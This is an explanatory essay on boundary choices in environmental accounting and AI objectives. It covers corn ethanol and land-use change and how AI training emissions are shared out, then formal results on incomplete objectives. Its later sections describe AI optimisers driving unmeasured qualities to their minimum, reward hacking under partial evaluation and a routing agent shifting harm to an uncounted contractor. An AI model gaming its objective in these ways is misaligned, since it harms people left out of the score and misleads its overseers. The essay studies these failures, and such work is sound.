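The marginal effects that consequential analysis relies on are very hard to know, even though it seems the obvious choice for anyone making a decision. Extra demand for electricity makes existing power stations run harder in the short run, but in the long run it may lead a company to build a wind farm or keep an old coal plant open. Ekvall reports that the results of models of Swedish electricity vary widely with the assumed fuel prices and policies. He concludes that nobody really knows, or will know, what a small change in demand does. He still considers consequential LCA more accurate than attributional LCA, which he recognises has other advantages.

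### Corn ethanol and land-use change

Early assessments of corn ethanol mostly found a modest climate benefit. Burning ethanol releases about as much carbon dioxide as burning gasoline, but the corn absorbed carbon while it grew, and analysts subtracted that. Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that this counted the carbon benefit of using land for fuel but left out the emissions it causes elsewhere. If farmers sell corn to ethanol plants, less is left for food and animal feed. Prices rise, and farmers around the world clear forest and grassland to grow more.

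They used a model of world agriculture to estimate what would happen if the United States produced an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year. This would take the corn from 12.8 million hectares. Corn prices would rise by 40% and American corn exports would fall by 62%. Farmers would bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation, including 2.8 million in Brazil. The results, again in grams of CO₂e per megajoule, were as follows (totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding):

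| | Gasoline | Corn ethanol | Corn ethanol with land-use change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the crop or crude oil | 4 | 24 | 24 |
| Refining | 15 | 40 | 40 |
| Burning the fuel | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| Carbon absorbed by the crop | 0 | −62 | −62 |
| Land-use change | – | – | 104 |
| **Total** | **92** | **74** | **177** |
| Compared with gasoline | | −20% | +93% |

Widening the boundary changed the estimate from a 20% saving in emissions to a near doubling, mainly because clearing land releases a lot of carbon at once, while the fuel saves a little each year. By these estimates, a hectare of corn grown for ethanol saves 1.8 tonnes of CO₂e a year, and clearing a hectare of forest releases between 604 and 1,146 tonnes.

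The figure of 104 g also depends on a boundary in time, because it spreads the emissions from clearing land over 30 years of fuel production. The total is 104 × 30 = 3,120 g for each megajoule of annual output. Ethanol offsets about 18 g of that a year, so offsetting all of it takes roughly 170 years. Searchinger and colleagues got 167 using unrounded figures. If they had spread the same emissions over 100 years, land-use change would have added 31 g instead of 104 g, and ethanol's emissions would have been only 14% higher than gasoline's. They chose 30 years partly because emission cuts in that period are important for avoiding irreversible damage.

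The repayment time also depends on other assumptions. It fell to 34 years in a scenario with higher crop yields, half the emissions per cleared hectare and cleaner ethanol production.

Their estimate is among the highest in the literature. Wang and colleagues also included land-use change in the United States and abroad, and with three of their four methods they got 59 to 62 g for corn ethanol, about a third below the 92 g for gasoline in the table above. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the official American estimate from 2010 was 20–21% below gasoline, just enough to meet the 20% reduction that federal rules required for a fuel to qualify as renewable.

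The dispute resumed when Lark, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, studied the policy's effects on American land. They found that the ethanol was no less carbon-intensive than gasoline, and likely at least 24% more so, even without counting likely effects abroad. USDA's *Review of Recent PNAS Publication on GHG Impacts of Corn Ethanol* (2022) attributes the difference from the official figure to their estimate of carbon lost from American soils, which moves that figure from 21.4% below gasoline to at least 24.3% above it.

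The ethanol industry rejected the study on the day it came out. The Renewable Fuels Association's *Preliminary Rebuttal to PNAS Report* (2022) accused the study of combining worst-case assumptions with cherry-picked data, and pointed out that the National Wildlife Federation had funded it. The association has an interest in the result too, but even disinterested analysts would still partly disagree, because nobody can observe how much land farmers would have ploughed without the policy. The case is strong evidence that leaving out land-use change can reverse the result, but weaker evidence of how much better or worse corn ethanol is than gasoline.

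Searchinger and colleagues also concluded that rules covering only direct effects would not stop forest clearing. If a government barred fuel grown on newly cleared forest, ethanol plants would buy corn from existing fields, and other farmers would clear forest to replace the food.

They also pointed out a gap in their own boundary. In their model, higher prices cut world meat consumption by 0.9% and dairy consumption by 0.6%, and around half of this effect came from poorer diets in developing countries. Eating less lowers emissions, so it counts as a benefit in a carbon account.

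### Which parts of an AI model's life get counted

Studies of AI's footprint differ widely in what they include. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 works published between 2019 and 2025 and sorts them by which stages of an AI system's life they cover. One work can cover several stages.

| Stage | Works covering it |
|---|---|
| Running the finished model | 36 |
| Final training run | 31 |
| Data centre construction and infrastructure | 25 |
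| Making the hardware | 20 |
| Experiments before the final run | 8 |
| Disposal | 8 |
| Creating and preparing datasets | 5 |
| Adapting the model after training | 0 |

The figure for data centres overstates coverage, because most of those works only multiply the computers' electricity use by a factor for cooling and other overheads, and leave out the buildings' concrete and steel. The zero in the last row means that no work treated adaptation, such as fine-tuning a model for a particular job, as a separate stage, though a few mention it or include it under training. One round of fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the energy of the original training, but many organisations may adapt the same model, and together they can use as much energy as the original training or more.

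Most studies report energy and carbon, but far fewer report water or materials, which can hide trade-offs. *From Cradle to Cloud* finds that manufacturing often causes most of the mineral depletion and toxicity, even though carbon-only studies tend to focus on electricity. Disposal usually accounts for a few percent of the climate impact but can matter much more for toxic pollution. A company that chose data centre sites by carbon alone could end up using more water.

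Company figures also have boundaries. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports about 1,312 kg of CO₂e for one of its H100 boards, which hold the processors for AI servers. This "cradle-to-gate" figure covers emissions only until the board leaves the factory, so it excludes the electricity the board will use. Google's 2025 measurements of its AI service cover the model in use, and include idle machines, cooling and water, which few industrial reports do. *From Cradle to Cloud* notes continuing criticism that companies are not open enough about the footprint of running their models.

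Even a complete per-prompt figure doesn't show how many prompts people send. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence*, report that Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite gains in efficiency. That total covers the whole company, so it can't isolate the effect of AI, but it shows that total emissions can grow even as efficiency improves.

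### Sharing out the training of a model

Developers train a model once, and it may then answer billions of requests. To give each request its share, an analyst divides the training emissions by the number of requests over the model's lifetime. Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, a paper that Amazon researchers published in July 2026, show that neither number is well defined. They identify four boundary choices that affect the training emissions:

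| Boundary | What it decides | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which work counts as training | The final run was about 50% of project emissions for the language model OLMo, 37% for BLOOM and 4% for the speech model Moshi |
| Power | Which electricity counts | Active processors used 54.5% of BLOOM's electricity, idle servers 32% and shared infrastructure 13.5% |
| Life cycle | Whether making the hardware counts | Manufacturing adds 20–30% by one estimate, and is about 14.5% of the total by another |
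| Geography | Which grid's emissions apply | 57 g per kWh for BLOOM and 429 g for GPT-3, a 7.5-fold difference |

For BLOOM, the narrowest boundary gives 24.7 tonnes of CO₂e. Adding idle servers and infrastructure raises this to 39.3 tonnes, adding hardware to 50.5, and adding the rest of the project to 123.8, five times the first figure. (These tonnages put the final run at 20%, 32% or 41% of the project, depending on what it includes, so they don't quite match the 37% that Bashir and colleagues give.)

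Most of the last increase comes from experiments, failed runs and evaluation. Bashir and colleagues argue that these are much too large to leave out. Moshi came from a new laboratory building a model from scratch, and the whole project emitted about 25 times as much as the final run. Including this work raises another allocation problem, because lessons from a failed run may also help with the next model. If the developer charges every experiment to the first model, the second will look cleaner than it should.

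The same electricity use can cause very different emissions depending on location. Training GPT-3 emitted 502 tonnes, about 20 times BLOOM's 25. Differences between the grids account for a factor of 7.5, and the remaining factor of about 2.7 comes mainly from GPT-3's greater electricity use. Bashir and colleagues therefore want developers to report energy and carbon separately. Some studies apply the average carbon intensity of the United States, which avoids revealing where the data centres are.

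Moving training to a cleaner grid lowers the attributional figure, but global emissions may not fall by as much, depending on which power stations change their output. In the hydropower example above, a developer that moved there could report 88 g per kWh while the gas plant meeting its demand emitted 400 g per kWh. Bashir and colleagues list the choice between average and marginal figures among the questions the industry would have to settle collectively.

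The number of requests is just as uncertain. Nobody knows at the time of training how popular a model will be or when a better one will replace it. The widely used models they list lasted between 13 and 25 months. Requests also vary, with a long conversation using several times as much computing as a one-word answer. For an illustrative large model, they calculated how much of each request's total emissions comes from training:

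| Boundary | 10 million requests a day | 100 million a day | 2.5 billion a day | 10 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Wide | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

Leaving training out of a per-request figure therefore matters little for an extremely popular model but a great deal for a model that few people use.

When many companies build on the same model, it is unclear who should report the emissions from training it. If every company that uses Meta's Llama 3 reports the full amount, the same emissions will be counted thousands of times, but if they all leave it to someone else, the emissions may not be counted at all. The usual allocation methods don't work well here. Splitting the emissions by use requires knowing each company's share of total use, which nobody can observe when anyone can download the model, and splitting them by value requires revenue figures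 that companies won't disclose. System expansion fails too, because the products built on the model don't substitute for one another.

A company that fine-tunes Llama 3 and reports only its own computing does roughly what the recycled-content convention allows a buyer of scrap to do. The two cases differ because any number of companies can copy a model, whereas a tonne of scrap can go into only one product at a time. One more download causes no more training, although strong demand may encourage the developer to train a successor.

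A wider boundary can lead to worse decisions. Bashir and colleagues include emissions from manufacturing hardware when they report a model's footprint, but say that a program choosing where to run the next job should leave them out. The servers already exist, so those emissions are the same wherever the job runs. A program deciding whether to buy more servers would need to count them.

None of these accounts includes what people do with AI. Schön and colleagues call environmental harms "systemic" when they come mainly from AI's integration into society and the economy rather than from its own use of resources. One route is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. If an AI tool made oil cheaper to extract, no data centre's account would include the emissions from burning the extra oil, or the savings from another tool that helped a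 factory use less power. Schön and colleagues say that quantifying these effects is uncertain, and their case studies rest on two interviews each, so the studies show how such harms could arise more than how large they are.

### Two ways around a corrected objective

An AI system's objective can include every direct effect and still leave out costs in both of these ways. Suppose the delivery firm from the earlier example corrects its routing agent's objective by subtracting the disturbance its own vans cause. The agent now sends half the trips through the residential streets (x = 0.5) and scores 25.

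Now suppose the agent can hire a contractor whose vans aren't in the firm's account. It can then send every trip through the residential streets in the contractor's vans. If the contractor charges 10 a day more than the trips cost to run, the firm's score rises to 80 − 10 = 70. The residents bear a cost of 80 and the contractor makes a profit of 10, so the net total for everyone falls from 25 to 0. The firm could prevent this by counting all the trips it pays for, whoever drives them.

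Other drivers' responses are harder to deal with. Go back to the firm using only its own vans, and suppose that each trip it keeps on the main road slows the traffic there and pushes some commuters into the residential streets, where they cause half as much disturbance as the van would have. The net result, ignoring the commuters' own delays, is then

100x − 20x² − 80(0.5 + 0.5x)²,

which is highest at x = 0.75, where it equals 2.5. The corrected objective still chooses x = 0.5, where the net result is 0. It counts the firm's vans perfectly and keeps too many of them on the main road.

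The firm could add a prediction of the commuters' behaviour to the objective, but the prediction might be wrong. If the agent expects commuters to divert and none do, it will choose x = 0.75 and get 18.75 instead of 25. That loss of 6.25 is larger than the 2.5 it would lose by ignoring commuters who do divert.

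## What optimisation does to quantities missing from the objective

In the delivery example, an objective that omitted the diverted commuters lost 2.5 a day compared with the best choice, and one that omitted the residents lost 25. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built a general model of incomplete objectives and asked when optimising one leaves people worse off than at the start.

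### A model of an incomplete objective

In the model, a person relies on a robot to change the world. The person cares about L attributes of the world, such as income, quiet and clean air, and prefers more of each. A state s is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute, and a utility function U gives the state's overall value.

Possible states must satisfy a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, which represents the limits on time, money and space. C increases whenever any attribute increases, so every attribute uses some of the shared resources. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

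The person can't list everything that matters, so the robot's objective is a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes. The robot then moves the world through possible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model assumes nothing about the route, and it doesn't assume that the robot makes mistakes or is hostile to the attributes it neglects.

The delivery firm fits this description. The two attributes are the firm's gain and the residents' quiet, the shared resource is the streets, and the agent's objective includes only the firm's gain.

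### Why omitted attributes fall to the floor

The first theorem is that if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has its lowest possible value in that state.

Suppose the robot has finished optimising and one omitted attribute, say quiet, is still slightly above its minimum. The robot could lower quiet a little, which would free some resources because every attribute uses some. It could then use those resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, by a small enough amount to stay within the constraint. Lowering quiet wouldn't change the score, because the proxy doesn't depend on it, but raising the included attribute would increase it. The robot could therefore have scored higher, which contradicts the assumption that it had finished.

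The argument doesn't depend on how much people value quiet or how many attributes the objective includes. Optimisation sends every omitted attribute to its floor, whether the objective includes one attribute out of 100 or 99. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes an earlier, informal description of the pattern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

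The theorem doesn't imply that anyone ends up worse off. A floor may be tolerable, and the gains may be worth it. When the residents' cost was only 8x², sending every van past their homes was also best for everyone together.

### A recommender system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that ranks posts for a website's users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the page are limited, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute equals 5.

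Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The site begins with a chronological or random feed, which is high in diversity and well-being. Take (1, 1, 7, 7) as the start, with a utility of 16, and zero as the floor for every attribute. If the system raises the two counted attributes together and lowers the two omitted ones together, it passes through these states:

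| Each counted attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the objective works well. Diversity and well-being are plentiful, and giving up 0.6 of each raises revenue and engagement quality by 2 each. The trade-off then gets steadily worse, until the system gives up the last unit of each to raise its score by 0.14. By then the community is worse off than it was with the chronological feed.

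Choosing a different pair doesn't help. Even an objective of diversity and well-being, the two attributes that revenue was displacing, ends at (0, 0, 7.07, 7.07), also with a utility of 14.14. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted every pair and found an eventual loss in each case. With three attributes in the objective, utility would end at about 17.3, which is better than the start but short of 20.

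### How bad the result can get

The floor at zero limits the damage in this example. The second theorem covers lower floors and depends on a condition called compactness. This condition requires that, for any utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have a utility of at least u, regardless of the floors, includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you keep pushing the world in one direction, it eventually becomes either impossible or worse than u.

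According to the theorem, compactness holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous. A proxy is dangerous if, for any level of utility, however low, and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy ends with utility at or below that level when the attribute's floor is low enough.

The proof extends the earlier one. Among the states with a utility of at least u, by compactness, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower the omitted attribute slightly, if the floor allows it, and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy counts. The new state scores higher than any state with a utility of at least u, so a robot that keeps raising its score will eventually reach states that all have a utility below u.

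Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Utility is x + y, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each extra unit of either attribute uses twice the resources of the one before. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, with a utility of 6.64. The proxy counts only happiness. Neth sets the floor for beauty at zero, and the other rows below show the same calculation with lower floors.

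| Floor for beauty | Final happiness | Final utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −100 lets the optimiser gain about 0.07 of happiness at a cost of 100 units of beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a form of diminishing returns is sufficient for compactness, given some technical assumptions about the form of U and C. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this takes. The condition is that every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Sensitivity also explains the turning point in the recommender example. Revenue starts with a much higher sensitivity than diversity, so moving resources to revenue helps. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are equal, and any further move does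 harm.

### Neth's objections and replacements

Neth accepts both theorems but doubts that compactness explains why optimising a proxy does harm. He first objects that the second theorem implies harm only if a floor is low enough, and it might not be. In the happiness example with a floor at zero, optimising the proxy lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 in a world that starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 in a world that starts at (2, 2). Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first world gets worse.

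The second objection is that compactness rules out any utility function with a lower bound. If no state has a utility below some value, every state passes the test at that value, including states with beauty at minus a million, so the set stretches to infinity. But a lower bound doesn't prevent the harm. Neth puts x + y through an S-shaped curve that squeezes utility between 0 and 1 without changing how it ranks states. Compactness fails, but the optimiser still ends in the same corner, and people starting at (3, 3) still end up worse off.

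He proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best overall, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. By the first theorem, the optimiser sends every omitted attribute to its floor, so it can't end in a best state. Actual Balance is stricter. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor at the start, and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the start. Optimisation must then end in a worse state than it started in.

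The delivery example satisfies Minimal Balance when the residents' cost is 80x², because the best choice, x = 0.5, leaves them some quiet. It fails the condition when the cost is 8x², which is why omitting that cost did no damage. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), so it correctly distinguishes the harmful case from the helpful one.

Actual Balance is enough to guarantee harm, but harm can also occur when the condition fails. In the recommender example, a site with no well-being but 5.77 of every other attribute has a utility of 17.3, above the starting value of 16. The same is true of a site with no diversity, so Actual Balance fails. The optimiser still lowers utility to 14.14 because it sends both omitted attributes to zero. Actual Balance misses this harm because it covers the loss of only one attribute at a time.

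The new conditions also require less information to apply. Compactness requires a numerical scale of utility, whereas Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states, and Minimal Balance requires only agreement on which states are best. For example, residents and a delivery firm might well agree that some quiet streets are better than none without agreeing on what an hour of quiet is worth.

Neth then defines two measures of the damage, ideal and actual proxy loss. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible utility minus the utility of the state that maximises the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of that proxy-maximising state. In the happiness example, the ideal loss is about 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), a gain in utility.

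The ideal proxy loss is the most that better measurement can be worth. If finding and maximising true utility costs more than that, the proxy is the better choice. In the delivery example the ideal loss is 25 a day, so society would benefit from paying anything less than that to measure the residents' cost and act on it. The firm would not benefit, because acting on it would cut its own gain by 35.

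All of these results concern the end state of optimisation. As Neth points out, they don't establish how long it takes to reach that state, and an optimiser might do good for years before it does harm.

### Agents that only partly follow the score

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot follows its proxy completely, whereas the AI agent in Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) partly shares its designer's aims. The agent divides limited effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation measures. A number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the evaluation drives the agent. In choosing where to put its effort, the agent gives a quality worth w to the designer a weight of λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation measures it and rewards it at r, but only (1 − λ)w if it is unmeasured.

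Wang and Huang prove that such an agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities. They present this as an application of a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure.

The neglect is milder here than in the first theorem. Suppose a job has two equally valuable qualities, only one of which is measured, and each equals the square root of the effort spent on it. With 100 units of effort, the ideal split is 50 and 50. If λ is one half and r equals w, the agent splits its effort 80 and 20, and total quality is about 5% below the ideal. An agent driven only by the evaluation would split it 100 and 0, and total quality would be 29% below the ideal.

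Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain more tools. Any two tools can interact, so 10 tools have 45 pairs and 100 tools have 4,950. If a fixed share of these pairs each need their own check, and the budget for checks grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that the evaluation covers falls towards zero.

Distortion does not always grow as coverage, the share of qualities that are measured, shrinks. In a job with one measured quality and 999 unmeasured ones, where the ideal is 0.1 units of effort for each, the agent gives each unmeasured quality 0.0997. There is too little measured work to draw much effort away. Low coverage becomes dangerous if the few measured qualities carry very large rewards, or if the agent barely shares the designer's aims.

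### Complete lists with the wrong weights

Adding every missing attribute to the objective would not necessarily prevent the harm. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute that people care about and differ from true utility only in how they weigh one attribute against another.

The Pareto frontier consists of the states where raising one attribute means lowering another. If the attributes can't grow or shrink without limit, every state on the frontier, including the one people like least, is the single best state according to some tradeoff proxy. In one example, an agent runs a restaurant and has accurate data on the number of meals served and on customer satisfaction. Its objective increases with both, but it can still score highest by serving as many meals as possible and giving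 up on satisfaction entirely.

In Neth's example, if the objective is three times happiness plus beauty, the optimiser ends with happiness at 3.91 and beauty at 2.32, for a utility of 6.23 instead of 6.64. If the weight on happiness is nine, utility falls to 5.17. Beauty falls to its floor of zero only when the weight is 19 or more, and the result is then the same as if the objective had left beauty out.

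A tradeoff proxy offers some protection because it at least leads to the frontier, where nothing is wasted. It can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has a shape that Cross and colleagues describe as not terribly natural.

An objective can agree with people about nearly every state and still give the worst one the highest value. In one example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. It values three of them exactly as people do, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. In a continuous version, such objectives exist however small the permitted disagreement is, because adding a narrow enough spike to the true values at the worst state produces one.

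These proofs show that catastrophic objectives exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how likely training is to produce one. The spike looks contrived, but wrong weights are much easier to imagine, since anyone who adds noise and money together has to choose an exchange rate between them.

### Putting a number on the externality

Kulynych, Overdorf and colleagues (2018), in *POTs*, define an externality in a way that applies to wrong weights as well as omissions. They imagine an unusually well-meaning company. Its system has settings θ, the true social benefit of those settings is B(θ), and the company's estimate of that benefit is B̂(θ). The company considers all the settings at which it can't improve either its own profit or B̂ without reducing the other, and from these it picks the one with the highest B̂. Call this θ*, and call the setting it would have picked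 with the true benefit θ°. The externality is

ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°).

When ΔB is negative, it measures the social benefit lost because the company optimised the wrong estimate. Kulynych and colleagues compare this loss to the gap Pigou described between private and social costs.

Suppose the delivery firm were this well-meaning. It wants to maximise the total for everyone, G − H, but counts the residents' cost at only a fraction of its true size. The agent then makes these choices:

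| Share of residents' cost counted | Trips through residential streets, x | Net total | ΔB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.54 | 24.8 | −0.2 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 24.1 | −0.9 |
| 60% | 0.74 | 19.5 | −5.5 |
| 37.5% or less | 1 | 0 | −25 |

A small error does little harm, but the harm grows faster than the error. Doubling the error from 10% to 20% makes the loss nearly five times as large. Kulynych and colleagues derive a similar pattern, in which the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. They assume that the error is small, that the chosen setting is close to the best one for the estimated benefit, and that the functions for profit, true benefit and estimated benefit are all smooth and strictly concave, like a hill with one rounded top. Such a hill is almost flat near its top, so a small step away from the top loses little height.

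The approximation fails in the last row, where the agent has reached the maximum, x = 1. Counting a third of the residents' cost there gives the same result as counting none of it. A designer could therefore add the vans' noise to the objective, give it too small a weight and see no change in what the vans do.

ΔB measures only the harm caused by a mistaken estimate. It leaves out the harm done by a firm that knows the damage it will cause and chooses profit anyway. Kulynych and colleagues recognise that companies often lack the incentive or the resources to maximise social benefit, and that no function can fully describe what people need. They also note that a company usually knows more about its users than about anyone else, so the people missing from its estimate tend to be non-users.

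### Truncated accounts and optimised omissions

An optimiser can increase a burden that its objective omits, whereas leaving a burden out of a life cycle assessment doesn't change its size. A burden small enough to leave out under a cut-off test can therefore become large during optimisation.

Suppose an analyst checks the delivery firm before it starts using the routing agent, when only one trip in a hundred goes through the residential streets. The firm's gain from those trips is 0.998 and the residents' cost is 0.008, or 0.8% of the gain, so the analyst can leave it out under a 1% cut-off. Doubling the estimate in a sensitivity check would bring it to only 1.6%, which wouldn't cause alarm either. The firm then gives the agent an objective that omits the residents' cost.

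| Share of trips, x | Firm's gain | Residents' cost | Cost as a share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 45 | 20 | 44% |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 100% |

Between the first row and the last, the firm's gain grows about 80-fold while the residents' cost grows 10,000-fold. The cost passes the 1% threshold when x reaches about 0.0125, so the analyst's conclusion would stop being true almost as soon as the agent started work.

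The analyst's measurement was correct, but it was of the wrong state of the world. A cut-off test for an objective would have to estimate the omitted cost at the point the optimiser is likely to reach, here x = 1. Such a test is closer to a consequential assessment, which estimates what a decision will change, than to an ordinary cut-off rule. It is also harder, because it requires predicting what the optimiser will do.

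An omission is also harder to correct in an objective than in an account. An analyst who learns that an account is missing 30% of the true total can correct it by publishing a better figure. If the firm learns about the residents' cost after a year, publishing the figure doesn't undo their year of lost sleep. The firm also can't fix the objective by adding the 0.8% that the analyst first measured, because it needs to know how the cost changes with x.

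The contrast weakens when a manufacturer acts on LCA totals. In the earlier comparison of two bottles, choosing the one with the lower counted total raises the true burden from 10 to 12. Repeated redesigns to lower the counted total could move even more of the burden outside the boundary.

The size of the possible error also differs. Published estimates of truncation typically run from 20% to 50% of a product's burden. Under the conditions of the second theorem, only the floors limit the loss from an optimised omission. The loss in the delivery example is much more limited, because x can't exceed 1.

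### When an omission does no harm

Many objectives leave things out without causing trouble, as a chess program's objective leaves out the weather. The proof of the first theorem assumes that lowering the omitted attribute frees a resource the optimiser can use. If the attribute shares no resource with what the objective includes, lowering it doesn't help the optimiser.

Suppose the recommender had two separate budgets, one limiting the squares of revenue and engagement quality to a total of 50, and the other doing the same for diversity and well-being. Starting from (1, 1, 5, 5), the system could reach the best state, (5, 5, 5, 5), by raising its two counted attributes and leaving the others alone. But the objective gives the system no reason to preserve the other two, so if two rankings earned the same score, it might pick the one that was worse for the community. Separate budgets are also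 less common than they look, because many activities draw on the same money, time and attention.

An omission can also be harmless when the counted attribute is worth more than what the optimiser gives up for it. In another of Neth's examples, the constraint is x + y ≤ 5, utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit of x the optimiser gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility.

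More often, designers rely on a correlation. Shorter routes use less fuel and usually make less noise, so a firm that minimises distance may also help residents. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine how far such a correlation can be trusted. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They treat the proxy score as the true goal plus an error, then look at how the average value of the goal among outcomes scoring above a threshold m changes as they raise m to represent stronger optimisation.

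If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more than the error, the average value of the goal approaches

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they move together. With a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, this is 0.8m. About four fifths of any high score is then real, and harder optimisation keeps helping. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and goal fades to nothing among the very highest scores.

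If the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the highest scores come mostly from enormous errors. In one worked example, large errors tend to occur where the value of the goal is low, and the average value of the goal falls towards zero as the score threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already proved that the tail of the error determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

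These statistical results describe choosing the best of a set of outcomes whose errors are already fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can also trade one attribute for another. A firm that minimises distance helps residents while it is removing detours, but harms them once the only way left to save distance is a short cut past their homes. Neth makes the general point that correlations can vanish under optimisation, and offers the first theorem as an explanation.

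Other omissions are harmless because the optimiser is weak. In the recommender example, the system could stop at a score of 14, which is 99% of the maximum, and the community would be no worse off than at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion about objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. In their model, random behaviour is safe because an agent has to be competent to do serious damage. For example, a coding agent at an electricity company that wrote random changes to the software that runs the grid would struggle to get even one accepted. A sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends towards catastrophe, but limiting its capability to the right level produces valuable results.

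It is hard to know where to set the limit. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because this would require a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and the true goal, and people can't write down the true goal. The paper considers the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI and calls for a limit on how far developers optimise it. That default is a judgement, not a theorem, since the results on tails cover only particular families of distributions. But even in the recommender example, someone watching only the score would see it climb from 2 to 14.14, with no sign that utility started to fall at 10.

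## Where the training objectives of AI systems draw their boundaries

The recommender's designers chose which two of four attributes to count. Anyone who trains a real AI system makes several choices of this kind, and most of them look like technical settings. A simplified objective for reinforcement learning is

J = average over training environments of Σ γᵗ r(oₜ), summed from t = 0 to T.

At each step t, the training software records some facts oₜ about what happened, and a scoring rule r turns them into a reward. Developers often build r from people's ratings. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, shrinks later rewards, and nothing after step T counts. Training changes the system to raise its average total discounted reward across the training environments.

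Each part of the formula can leave something out, as the delivery firm shows:

| Part of the objective | What the firm might leave out | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in oₜ | Noise, which the vans don't record | Residents |
| Time (γ and T) | Road damage that appears after the firm's contract ends | Taxpayers |
| Means | Speeding, if the reward records only arrival times | Other road users |
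| Place | Children playing, if the traffic simulator has none | Children and parents |
| Ratings behind r | The views of people who never order a parcel | Non-customers |

Means are really one more set of variables, because a reward ignores them when oₜ records only the result.

### The variables a reward reads

When a reward checks answers against a list, correct answers missing from the list earn nothing and wrong answers on it earn full marks. Developers increasingly use language models to write these lists. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of using such a list as a training reward in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*.

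The task was to read a definition and an example sentence and give one word with that meaning. Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small language model, wrote answer keys for 2,400 of these questions. The keys contained about half the valid answers in WordNet, a large lexical database (a recall of 0.51). Chen and colleagues then trained copies of a smaller model in two ways that differed only in the answer key used to assign the reward.

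| Key used in training | Answers that WordNet lists as valid | Wrong answers among those the model-written key accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.7% | 26.4% |
| Model-written key | 72.6% | 17.9% |
| WordNet key | 91.1% | 4.1% |

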